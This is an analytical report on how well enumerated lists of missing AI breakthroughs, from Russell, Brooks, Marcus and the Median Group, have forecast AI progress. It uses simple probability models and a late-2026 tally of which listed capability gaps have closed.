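# Counting the missing breakthroughs: how well lists of gaps have forecast AI progress

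## Lists of missing breakthroughs and the argument built on them

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have long disagreed about how far off human-level AI is, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. One common way to estimate this, especially before 2020, was to list what people could do and machines could not, treat each item as a problem that needed a breakthrough, and ask how long the breakthroughs would take. A long list of hard problems suggested a distant date. This method is called gap enumeration here. It is appealing because the items are concrete, and a specialist with nothing useful to say about "intelligence" in general can often say how hard one item looks.

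Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, gave a clear example around 2019 in an interview for a publisher of book summaries, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*. The interviewer wanted to know which major breakthroughs human-level AI still required. Russell named four kinds of system that researchers did not yet have:

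- systems with a real understanding of human language, as opposed to a superficial one;
- systems that manage their own thinking, so that they spend their computation on what helps with the task;
- systems that learn concepts and theories cumulatively, building on what they know instead of starting afresh each time;
- systems that reason and plan over long time scales.

Language models have since largely closed the language gap, and the record on the other three is more mixed.

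Russell ranked planning as the most important of the four breakthroughs, and he thought it required a new idea rather than faster computers. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, could look 60 or more moves ahead. Driving to work involves tens of millions of motor control decisions. A program that planned the drive the way AlphaGo plans a game would have to look more than a hundred thousand times further ahead, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with every extra step. People avoid this problem by thinking at dozens of levels at once, from small movements of the steering wheel up to the drive itself, a week's project or a career. A planner that grouped ten small steps into one larger step, and repeated this at each level, would cover ten million steps in only seven levels. Machines of the time mostly could not invent such levels for themselves.

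He agreed that human-level AI was "several breakthroughs away" but did not turn the list into a date, and he immediately warned that breakthroughs can happen overnight. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford stated categorically that extracting energy from atoms was impossible. The next day, Leo Szilard conceived the neutron-induced nuclear chain reaction. This is a single anecdote, picked because it is striking, and Szilard had only a concept; the first controlled chain reaction came in December 1942. But it shows that a leading expert's view of what is out of reach can be obsolete a day later, which makes it hard to infer a date from such an expert's list.

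Russell was just as careful in the preface to *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book that prompted the interview, where he wrote that nobody can predict exactly how the technology will develop or on what timeline. In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell (2022) again called for conceptual breakthroughs in language understanding, decision-making over long time scales and the cumulative use of knowledge in learning, and described them as "inherently unpredictable". He quoted John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and guessed that it would take five to 500 years. Russell thought this was still true.

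Going from a list like Russell's to a claim about time therefore requires an extra inference, which Russell himself made only in part. In this report, the "counting argument" is the inference that because certain breakthroughs are missing, human-level AI is at least a certain amount of time away.

### Gaps, insights, scaling and timelines

A gap is a capability that people have and current AI systems lack, and that somebody has named as still necessary for human-level AI. The lists include long-range planning, for example, but not a sense of smell. Most AI systems can't smell, but hardly anyone thinks cognitive work depends on it.

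A targeted insight is a new idea devised to close one particular gap. For Russell's planning item, an example would be a method for discovering useful levels of abstraction, invented because planners lacked them. Targeted insights differ from general methods, which improve many abilities at once, and from scaling, which improves a system with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) while keeping broadly the same method.

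The line between insight and scaling is less clean than those definitions suggest. Miles Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, set out four ways in which hardware and algorithms interact:

- Faster chips let researchers run a given algorithm with more parameters and more data, and so solve harder tasks.
- Better software can spread the work over many machines, so that researchers can use hardware that would otherwise sit idle.
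- Either one can substitute for the other where speed is concerned, since a more efficient algorithm on an old chip may match an older algorithm on a new chip.
- Faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, which speeds up the search for new algorithms.

Brundage also cited a 2013 analysis of several domains by Katja Grace, who found that algorithmic progress had contributed roughly 50–100% as much to performance as hardware progress. When a gap closes after a big increase in computing power and a dozen engineering improvements, people can disagree in good faith about whether an insight closed it. It is still useful to distinguish such insights from engineering improvements. A way to split the training of a network across a thousand machines is a real idea, but nobody listing missing abilities would have included it, because it is not about language or planning.

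A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. The useful kind is a probability distribution over possible dates. For example, a review of published timelines by the research group Epoch AI summarised Ajeya Cotra's well-known "biological anchors" report as giving an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's report works from the amount of computation in brains and in evolution, not from a list of gaps. Forecasters often reduce such a distribution to one year, and the choice matters because the most likely year and the median can be years apart. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from AI Futures Project, whose AI 2027 scenario drew on a forecast built from gaps, separates the modal year, which is the single most likely one, from the median arrival date, by which there is a 50% chance that the milestone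 has been reached.

Targets also differ. Russell's essay defines general-purpose AI as systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where humans, or groups of humans, can perform well. This is harder than doing nearly all cognitive work, because it includes physical tasks and requires fast learning as well as competence. Closing a particular gap can be necessary for one target but not the other, so two people with identical lists may reasonably forecast different dates.

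### What people use a list for

A list of gaps is often a research agenda that helps a graduate student or a funding body decide what to work on. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, which launched AI as a field, was such a list. Its organisers picked out several problems and expected a significant advance on at least one of them if a carefully chosen group of scientists worked together for a summer. Russell remarks in *Human Compatible* that researchers are still working on all of them. The schedule was badly off, but the choice of problems was excellent. An agenda is good if work on its items turns out to be fruitful, however long that work takes.

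A list can also support a claim that human-level AI is not near. Russell used his this way in 2022, when he wrote that suggestions that more data or computing power would be enough "seem overly optimistic" and then named the areas where conceptual breakthroughs were still missing. A list can also be the basis for a dated forecast, in which someone assigns a number of years to each item and adds them up. Unlike the agenda, the claim and the forecast can be wrong about timing, so only they have a forecasting record.

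A list of missing breakthroughs can support the claim that human-level AI is not coming soon even if the list is incomplete. It needs only one item that is both necessary and slow, because human-level AI cannot arrive before its slowest necessary part. Any obstacles left out could only push the date back further. Predicting a date requires a complete list and an estimate of how long each item will take.

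### The five premises of the counting argument

Brundage's main complaint in 2015 was that people rarely specified their theories of AI progress in enough detail for anyone to test the assumptions. The counting argument is a good case. It usually took up a sentence or two, and most of what it depended on went unstated. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Each gap needs its own insight.
2. The gaps are separate.
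3. The list is complete.
4. Every item is necessary, and recognisable when closed.
5. Forecasters can estimate the pace at which gaps close.

**Each gap needs its own insight.** If researchers can close a gap by scaling or with a general method they already have, it is still something machines cannot do, but it adds no breakthrough to the count. Russell gave an argument for this premise. Language systems in 2022 processed thousands of times more text in a few days than any human has ever read, but their grasp of language was brittle and often parrot-like. He thought that if that much data had not produced understanding, something other than data must be missing. He expected the field to swing back over the following decade, away from relying on deep networks trained end to end and toward modular systems built on logic and probability, with deep learning connecting them to raw perceptual data.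 He said this view was far from universally shared.

Adding up waiting times makes sense only if the gaps are separate, so that closing one does not also close another or bring it much nearer. Forecasters often assume this because it makes the calculation easy. Epoch AI's review finds this weakness in a forecast of whole brain emulation (running a detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer). The forecast treated the components as arriving independently, although rapid progress in brain scanning would probably speed up neuroscience.

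**The list is complete.** Human-level AI is further off than a list suggests if its author missed an obstacle, and closer if a route the author did not foresee bypasses some of the items. Brundage gives integration as a plausible example of a missed obstacle. Having one system that is good with language and another that is good at perception does not give you a system that can do a job requiring both. Integration is easy to leave off a list because specialists tend to list the problems of their own subfields.

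**The argument assumes that every item on the list is necessary and that people can recognise when a gap has been closed.** A machine might do the same work as people without having all of their abilities. Russell asked for "real, rather than superficial" understanding of language, but in the interview he offered no test for telling them apart. Without one, two people can look at the same system and disagree about whether the item is still on the list. In his essay, Russell also argues that there will be no single moment at which AI reaches the goal and "exceeds human intelligence", because abilities in different branches of cognition vary so much from one AI system to another.

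**Forecasters can estimate the pace at which gaps close.** Converting a count of gaps into a number of years requires this premise. Without some view about pace, four missing breakthroughs are compatible with four years or four centuries. Even a forecast of "not near" depends partly on it, because the forecaster has to think that at least one of the items will be slow. This premise is the one Russell rejected, though he came close to asserting some of the others. In the interview he presented his four items as *the* list of major breakthroughs still to come, which sounds like a claim of completeness, but the 2022 essay is worded more loosely.

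Errors in the five premises would shift the forecast in different directions. Human-level AI comes sooner than the count implies if one insight closes several gaps, scaling closes some of them, or some items turn out to be unnecessary. It comes later if the list misses an obstacle, and an error about pace could make it sooner or later. Someone who doubts all five premises equally should therefore expect, on balance, that the counting argument gives dates that are too late, though how much too late depends on the size of each error.

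### Four insights at one per decade

Brundage's survey of the forecasting literature found that quantitative technology forecasts have generally done better than qualitative ones, and that AI predictions from explicit models have generally done better than those from intuition. This is a reason to put numbers on the argument from missing breakthroughs. A hypothetical example can show how the numbers work.

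Suppose human-level AI needs exactly four more insights, each of which depends on the one before, and researchers find one per decade on average. The mean wait is then 4 × 10 = 40 years.

A useful timeline needs a distribution as well as a mean, which requires an assumption about how individual waits vary. The simplest is that the chance of the next insight arriving in a given year stays the same, however long people have already been looking. If insights arrive once per decade on average, that chance is about 9.5% each year. Short waits are then common and very long ones are rare, but the long ones raise the average, so half of all waits end within seven years even though the mean is ten. Under this model, some insights will arrive the morning after an expert has called them impossible.

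Adding four such waits together produces what statisticians call a gamma distribution. The chance that researchers are still waiting after *t* years is

P(T > t) = e^(−t/10) × [1 + t/10 + (t/10)²/2 + (t/10)³/6]

Each of the four terms in the square brackets, multiplied by the factor in front, gives the chance that researchers have found exactly none, one, two or three of the insights by year *t*. At least one insight is still missing in each of these cases, so the four chances add up to the chance that human-level AI has not yet arrived. For *t* = 40 the sum is about 0.43, so there is a 57% chance that human-level AI has arrived within the mean wait of 40 years.

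The median time to find all four insights is a little under 37 years, and the most likely time is 30 years. The middle 80% of outcomes fall between about 17 and 67 years. The chance of finding all four is roughly 2% within a decade and 14% within two.

A forecast built from parts can come out too short if it adds up the median wait for each part. The median wait for each insight is 6.9 years, and adding the four together gives 28 years. That is about nine years short of the true median, because adding medians doesn't account for the long waits that pull the total up. AI Futures Project warns of the same effect in its own work, where setting every parameter of a model to its median value sometimes gives an arrival date significantly different from the median of many simulations with randomly drawn parameters.

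The example also shows why Russell's warning about overnight breakthroughs weakens the counting argument less than it first appears to. If the first of the four insights arrived tomorrow, the mean wait would still be 30 years. Researchers would have to be lucky several times in a row to reach human-level AI soon. A long list therefore makes the forecast less sensitive to luck with any one item, and I suspect most people who found long lists reassuring had something like this in mind, whether or not they ever did the sum. But this depends entirely on treating the four waits as separate. If one idea could deliver three of the insights at once, a single breakthrough would be enough to make the forecast badly wrong.

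The range of 17 to 67 years is also too narrow to be anyone's real timeline. It allows only for luck in the timing of each discovery, and treats both the number of insights (four) and the rate (one per decade) as known. If the true rate were one insight every five years, every figure would halve, to a median of about 18 years and a range of 9 to 33. At one every twenty years, the median would be about 73 years and the range 35 to 134. A forecaster who cannot choose between those rates should have a range that covers most of all three, even before allowing for doubt about the number of insights. McCarthy's range of five to 500 years was partly a joke, but it is closer to the width a range should have when the pace is unknown.

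### The Median Group's insight model

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation in Berkeley, published an interactive model that forecasts when AI will arrive by counting insights.

Its researchers first compiled a list of major technical insights behind modern AI, recording who discovered each one. The earliest entry dates from Han-dynasty China. According to Epoch AI, they included a discovery if it was at least as significant as the LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network design from the 1990s that made it practical to learn from long sequences such as sentences. They then fitted a straight line to the running total since 1945 and found that insights had arrived at a roughly constant rate.

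That gives a pace, but the forecast also needs the number of insights still to come. To estimate this without listing the missing insights, the user guesses what fraction of the necessary insights people have already found. The model then extends the straight line until it reaches the total.

The answer depends heavily on that guess. As a simplified illustration, suppose we count only the insights found in the 73 years between 1945 and 2018 and assume a constant rate. If those are half of what AI needs, the other half will take another 73 years. If they are 80%, the rest will take about 18 years. If they are 10%, it will take more than 650. We can't tell from the historical record which of these is right, because a list of past discoveries doesn't show how many remain.

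Users who do not want to commit to one fraction can choose a Pareto distribution instead. This has a very long tail and is often used for quantities such as wealth, where most values are modest and a few are enormous. In its simplest form, it gives an even chance that the total number of insights is more than double the number already found, and a one in ten chance that it is more than ten times as large. Other settings stretch the tail much further. The version that Epoch AI summarised gives a 4% chance of human-level or transformative AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. The median is so late mostly because the long tail includes the possibility that people have found only a small fraction of the insights AI requires, in which case the straight-line trend would take many centuries to cover the rest.

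Epoch AI also doubted the straight line. Later insights may come more slowly if researchers found the easy ones first, or faster as investment in research grows. The apparently constant rate since 1945 is a little odd, because the number of people working on AI grew enormously over that period. Perhaps insights get harder to find at about the rate that the field grows. Recent insights may also have been undercounted because nobody had yet had time to see which ones mattered, in which case the true line would bend upward. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five timeline models by how far they trusted them, the insight model received an average weight of 0.03, against 0.50 for Cotra's biological anchors. These weights are one team's opinion and don't test either model, and Epoch AI asked readers not to take them too literally.

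The Median Group defined insights as fundamental advances in understanding that improve what machines can do without using more resources, and tried to separate their effect from that of more computing power. It argued that computing power is expensive and finite, and that without a paradigm-shifting improvement in computing itself, allocating it carefully would not be enough to keep AI advancing. This assumption, the most important in the analysis, is a strong form of the counting argument's first premise. It was a respectable view in 2018, and Russell still held a similar one in 2022. But the dataset could not have shown it to be wrong, because a capability that came from training a larger network on more text would not have added a row to the table of insights or moved the fitted line.

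## What became of the listed items

Russell's list is now about seven years old, and two others, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologist Gary Marcus, are more than eight. Enough time has passed to check which of the listed items machines still lack.

The verdicts below are as of late 2026 and use each author's own description of the item. An item counts as closed if existing systems do most of what the author described, partly closed if they do a fair share of it, and open if they do little of it. Results from research labs count as well as products, but one polished demonstration is not enough. If a system passes the obvious tests for an ability but there are good reasons to doubt that it has the ability, the item gets one verdict on the tests and another on the ability.

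In 2018, Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, set AI researchers goals such as the language understanding of a four-year-old and the manual dexterity of a six-year-old. He refused to attach a test to any of them because he wanted well-informed people to judge a system after spending a long time with it. He worried that an exam designed for people only works on people. A student who passes a calculus exam can usually do many related things that a calculus program may not be able to do. This seems right, so evidence from real work, where it exists, counts for more here than exam scores.

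### Russell's four breakthroughs

The gap in real understanding of language has closed by any practical test. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the nonprofit METR, compares AI agents with skilled professionals who generally receive the same written instructions. Working from such instructions, agents can now complete some jobs that take the professionals more than a day. People still dispute whether this understanding is "real", and Russell's wording leaves that open.

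Systems that manage their own thinking are partly here. Since late 2024, "reasoning" models have worked through problems in writing before answering, and they generally write more when the problem is harder. But they are not good at deciding what deserves the effort. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The models tended to rely on their first attempts at research tasks and struggled to pick out the key findings.

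The gap in cumulative learning has also partly closed. Developers now routinely train one general model and adapt it to new tasks, and the adapted model draws on what it already knows, as Russell wanted. But a model in ordinary use does not build on its experience the way an employee does. Brooks (2026) argued in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that this would need some form of memory for past events, and probably continuous updating of the model itself, and that work on both had "a ways to go".

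Long-range planning, which Russell ranked first, has the best measurements. METR times human experts on each task, then fits a curve for each AI model that relates its chance of success to the time the experts needed. In its simplest form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. A task of length *h* gives the model a 50% chance. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long it can run, and models usually finish several times faster than the experts.

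The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is a little over three working days, still short of the week-long project among Russell's examples. If the trend held, the horizon would reach a 40-hour week about two months later.

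The 27-hour figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. If those times were systematically off by as much as one skilled person typically differs from another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27 hours anywhere from 12 to 62. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different problem, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth in horizons look less impressive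 and the growth since then look more impressive.

Success on these tasks may not amount to planning in Russell's sense. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, well specified and automatically scored, unlike a week-long project with colleagues. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also did worse on some of METR's newer tests, which call for judgement. Asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

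None of the six models that Hong tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging about 82% of that standard. The gap in planning is therefore partly closed. Models can do well-defined work that would take a person several days, but they are less dependable on messy work, and nobody has shown one managing anything like a career.

### Brooks's seven hard things

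Brooks ran an AI laboratory at MIT and co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In July 2018, Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, listed seven things that AI of the day could "hardly do at all". He had in mind two imaginary machines, a robot that looks after an elderly person at home and a planner without a body that could design, say, a hospital's dialysis ward.

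| Item | What Brooks said was missing | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real perception | Seeing colours, objects and faces as dependably as people do, even in odd light or poor images | Partly closed |
| Real manipulation | Hands that can find keys in a pocket, pack an order, handle cloth or put a person to bed | Open |
| Reading a book | Using common sense to fill in what the writer left out, and learning skills from text or video | Closed for text |
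| Diagnosing and repairing things | Noticing that the toilet won't flush; assembling furniture in an unfamiliar house | Partly closed |
| Relating behaviour to maps | Getting around without GPS; simulating how people would move through a planned building | Partly closed |
| Writing or debugging a program | Understanding and improving real, messy code | Closed |
| Bonding with people | Empathy in both directions | Open |

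Brooks's example for perception was a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which a vision system built for driving had read as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. He thought human vision depended on "perhaps a hundred" evolved tricks, such as seeing a red object as red under any light. Today's models can describe most ordinary photographs, and Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers through several American cities. But people can still make images that fool neural networks, and the taxis still ask remote staff for help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks took this as a sign of how much human support the cars need, though some of the requests were probably due to Waymo's caution rather than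 failures of perception.

Manipulation has progressed less. In September 2026 the robotics company Figure tested humanoid robots in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Adcock (2026), who runs Figure, said the company had rented the homes and given the robots no new training for them. The robots did chores such as making beds and folding towels, and succeeded in 237 of 420 blind trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. With the same hardware and task data but without Figure's general pretraining, the success rate was 9%. The improvement from pretraining is a small example of what Russell meant by cumulative learning, since the robots did better at new jobs because of what they had learned elsewhere.

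Cloth was one of the materials that Brooks said robots "just can not" handle, so this is real progress, though still far from what a human hand can do. In his January scorecard, Brooks wrote that suction grippers had become much better at picking items from jumbled piles, but that progress on jointed hands was very slow. In the summer, he said in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he knew of no robot that could repeatedly perform even one of the physical tasks of elder care, such as getting someone out of bed. Two of the strongest general models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, scored zero on manipulation in Robots' Last Exam, a new test of controlling a robot body in workplace jobs such as making milk tea and working a till, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), from the Chinese portal Sina. Someone who gives more weight to the towels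 could fairly call this item partly closed.

Brooks used "reading a book" to mean supplying the background knowledge that writers leave out. He borrowed examples from Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin in a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or the pin. Current models answer such questions easily. He added that even mathematical proofs leave steps for the reader to fill in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems.

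In a fairly literal test in 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Other researchers later found that most of the benefit in such experiments came from the book's translated example sentences and little from its explanations of grammar, whereas a good student would also learn from the explanations. The verdict covers only text, because learning a physical skill from a video is much less advanced.

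Brooks's minimum requirement for diagnosis and repair was a machine that could tell which tradesperson to call. A language model can usually do that from a description or a photograph. His harder example was flat-pack furniture, which he broke into nine steps, from noticing the delivery to handling the screws. Software could now do a couple of them, understanding the instructions and planning where to put the pieces. The steps that need hands are harder for machines. The second step was getting the boxes up any stairs and inside, and Brooks said in his summer update that nobody had plausibly demonstrated a robot carrying a package from a van into a house.

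Brooks thought maps were the closest of the seven items to being solved, and he was half right. Some home robots now navigate a floor impressively well, but as of January he had seen no laboratory demonstration of one that could cross a cluttered home and get up or down a single step. Figure's later test in unfamiliar homes weakens that complaint a little, but it showed a robot making a bed, not climbing stairs. The dialysis-ward planner would have to simulate staff and patients moving around a building that does not exist yet. That is largely a programming job, and Brooks's list has held up worst on programming.

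Brooks wrote that AI able to read, debug, improve and write code was "about as far away as it is possible to be". To show why, he removed the meaningful names from a one-line routine that reverses a list and sent it to two experienced colleagues. One worked out what it did, and the other guessed only that it walked down a list. He also explained a short function from the Macintosh's text editor in a paragraph and guaranteed that no AI program of the day could do the same. (He mistakenly took the function to favour encodings that use one byte per character, when it puts Unicode encodings at the top of a menu.) Coding assistants now routinely explain functions like these. His two examples are no longer much use as tests, since the essay has been public for years and models have probably trained on it. However, METR found in November that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested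 on coding and optimisation tasks.

Even people who follow these measurements professionally have struggled to forecast them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors report came up earlier, forecast that the best horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this much too conservative, because a new model had just scored about 12 hours when the previous best was about five. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November came from harder tasks and is only loosely comparable, but Cotra's January forecast looks better now than it did in March.

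Bonding was the most speculative item. Around 2000 Brooks's student Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head that reacted to tone of voice and eye contact. It understood no English and spoke only nonsense syllables, yet a visitor held something like a conversation with it and showed it his watch. So people could already warm to a machine when Brooks wrote his list, and the popularity of companion chatbots since then is further evidence of this. But Brooks asked whether people and robots could have "true empathy for each other". Chatbots produce sympathetic replies and would pass many tests of empathy, but no agreed test shows whether they feel anything, so it is still unknown whether a machine can empathize with a person.

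### "Supremely confident"

Brooks was "supremely confident" in the essay that it would take more than fifty years for a program to meet all the requirements for an MIT degree, which means not before the summer of 2068. James Slagle's program had beaten MIT undergraduates on a freshman calculus exam in 1961, and Brooks supposed that some readers might expect programs to pass more and more MIT courses until one qualified for a degree.

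An MIT bachelor's degree requires core mathematics and science, laboratory work, a major, swimming, and eight subjects in the humanities, arts and social sciences. Brooks was wrong about the written work by more than forty years. Nobody seems to have put a model through four years of MIT coursework, so the evidence is indirect. But it's hard to believe that a system scoring 98% on research-level mathematics would fail undergraduate problem sets, and essays are the easiest work for language models. The laboratory work and swimming need a body, so no AI has met all the requirements, and his claim, read strictly, still holds for now. It holds only because of these physical requirements, which Brooks said were not his main reason.

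Brooks's main reason was that in the 57 years since Slagle's program, no work building on it had come close to earning a degree. That was good evidence about programs built for one exam, but much weaker evidence about a system that learns many subjects at once, and Brooks had no such system to examine.

He could reply that passing exams is not competence. Epoch AI's results partly support him, since models that do very well on exams fell short on its ordinary office tasks. But an MIT degree certifies coursework, and many new graduates would probably fall short on those tasks too.

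### Brooks's own scorecard

Brooks published a separate set of forecasts on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every year since. In January 2026 he concluded that they had "held up pretty well" and that on the whole he had been a little too optimistic. One forecast he got wrong was that a conversational agent able to carry long-term context would be in use by 2025. He granted that coding assistants had made "real progress" in a field he called high-impact but narrow.

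Brooks correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would grow out of work already in print. Language models filled that role in 2023, and the paper behind them dates from June 2017. Brooks acknowledges that he had no idea it would be language models. A few months after making the forecast, he judged programming to be very far off, because the forecast didn't specify which of his seven items the advance would affect.

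These scorecards are a more flattering test than the list of seven. The AI forecasts cover robots, conversation and the mood of the press, but not programming or the MIT degree. Many of the forecasts also say "no earlier than" a given year, so slow progress can only help them. For example, Brooks predicted that robots would not deliver packages through front doors before 2028. He now expects it to take much longer and counts the prediction as correct. Predicting "no earlier than 2028" for everything would have worked well for robots but badly for software.

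In August 2026, Brooks argued for patience in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He wrote that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and widespread use takes decades more. Neural networks took about sixty years to get from the artificial neurons of 1960 to today's language models. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made in all of his examples. His history is sound, but it doesn't justify the 2018 list, because if ideas take sixty years to mature, a forecaster needs to know how many of those years have already passed. In 2018, the work that would lead to coding assistants was near the end of its sixty years and work on robot hands was not, but the list made both look equally hopeless.

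### Marcus's ten limits

*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which Marcus published in January 2018, listed ten problems with deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks. Marcus wrote that deep learning needs too much data, transfers poorly to new situations, has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure and does poorly at open-ended inference. It is also opaque, integrates badly with prior knowledge and cannot by itself distinguish causes from correlations. Finally, it relies on the world staying much the same, gives answers that people cannot fully trust and is hard to engineer with. Marcus concluded that human-level AI would require adding other techniques to deep learning.

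The listed gaps in what systems can do have mostly closed or nearly closed. Language models handle nested sentences, infer what a text leaves unstated and apply general knowledge to new problems. The listed weaknesses of the method itself have been more persistent. Brooks complained in January 2026 that training a large model takes so many examples that it costs billions of dollars, and that models still invent legal precedents. Models are also still opaque, though less so than before. Causation and the stable world fall in between, since models reason about causes quite well in writing but go out of date once training stops.

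Marcus has not withdrawn the argument. In June 2025, Apple researchers reported that reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Marcus took the result as support for a point he had been making since the 1990s, that neural networks generalise well within the range of their training examples and badly outside it. He has also bet against Miles Brundage on related doubts. Some of this disagreement is about what counts as deep learning. Today's systems also search the web and run code, so a closed item doesn't show that neural networks were enough on their own.

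### What the tally can show

Of the 11 items from Russell and Brooks, three are closed, six are partly closed and two are open. All 11 fairly described what machines could not do at the time, which was the subject Russell and Brooks knew best. People who dismissed the lists as pessimism were wrong about the systems of 2018 and 2019.

Knowing what a system lacked turned out to be little help in predicting how long the gap would last. Brooks expected the gap in maps to close soonest and thought programming was too far off to foresee, but the programming gap closed first. He knew both fields and had written software for decades. He judged how far off each task was by how much a person has to know and infer to do it, which was a poor guide to the order in which machines would learn the tasks.

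The tally also depends on whether physical skills count. Brooks is a roboticist, and his list leans toward things a robot in a home would need. Human-level AI here means cognitive work, so physical skills matter less than they do on his list. Most of the other items involve reading, programming, working out what has gone wrong and simulating a building, and machines now do most of that. Someone who wants a robot to look after an elderly parent would draw the opposite conclusion from the same essay, because that job requires physical skills.

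Whether a "partly closed" item counts as closed depends on the scorer's judgment. In the earlier example of four insights arriving at one per decade, the chance of finding at least one within seven years is about 50%. A strict scorer would count one of Russell's four items as closed in seven years and have no reason to doubt that rate. A generous scorer would count the other three as closed too, a result with a probability of about 0.6% under the same model. Both scorers could report the evidence accurately. Brooks's scorecards also depend on judgment. He uses the category "hemming and hawing" when something he thought was far off appears to have happened but isn't what people had promised. His example is Waymo, whose cars he calls less than driverless because people help them remotely. The distinction is sensible, but Brooks himself decides when it applies.

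Scoring only famous lists adds a bias that is harder to measure. People like to quote confident predictions that failed, but have little reason to cite an obscure list of hard problems in robotics that is still accurate. That would make lists in general look worse than they are. These three lists also come from the same two years and overlap heavily on language and common sense, so the arrival of language models affected all three at once, and they are closer to one observation than to three. A fair sample would include lists from every decade. The problems set for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, for example, were all still open eight years later.

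## Whether each gap needed its own insight

Machines have at least partly closed nine of the 11 gaps that Russell and Brooks listed. The counting argument depended on each gap needing its own breakthrough. If researchers closed some of them by scaling up existing systems, the number of gaps was weak evidence of how long progress would take, even though every gap was real.

A gap can close through a targeted insight, a general method devised for another purpose, or scaling. Most cases involve a mixture of these. They can be separated by comparing the first system that closed the gap with the most similar earlier system that didn't. If the two differ only in scale, scaling closed the gap. If they also differ in an idea, that idea counts as a targeted insight if its inventors devised it for this gap, and as a general method if they devised it for something else. If another system soon closes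 the same gap without the idea, the idea wasn't necessary.

The transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, was an insight. But its inventors were working on machine translation in 2017, so for common sense or programming it counts as a general method. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind they prefer, was also an insight. Its purpose was to get systems to do what people want, which was not on any of the three lists, so it counts as general too. Collecting thousands of practice examples of one kind of puzzle is targeted work, but the technique is old and hardly an insight. The rule tests only whether somebody counting gaps would have been right to count an idea, regardless of how clever it was.

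### What experts expected before GPT-3

For a study published in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, shortly before OpenAI published its language model GPT-3. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest were philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists, mathematicians and an engineer. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Cremer asked what limited deep learning as a route to AI that could match average adults on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks.

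The experts named 40 limitations between them. Cremer also identified five open questions behind their disagreements: whether neural networks form abstract concepts, how well they generalise, whether they can build causal models of the world, whether long-range planning would emerge in complex enough environments, and whether a system has to learn by intervening in the world.

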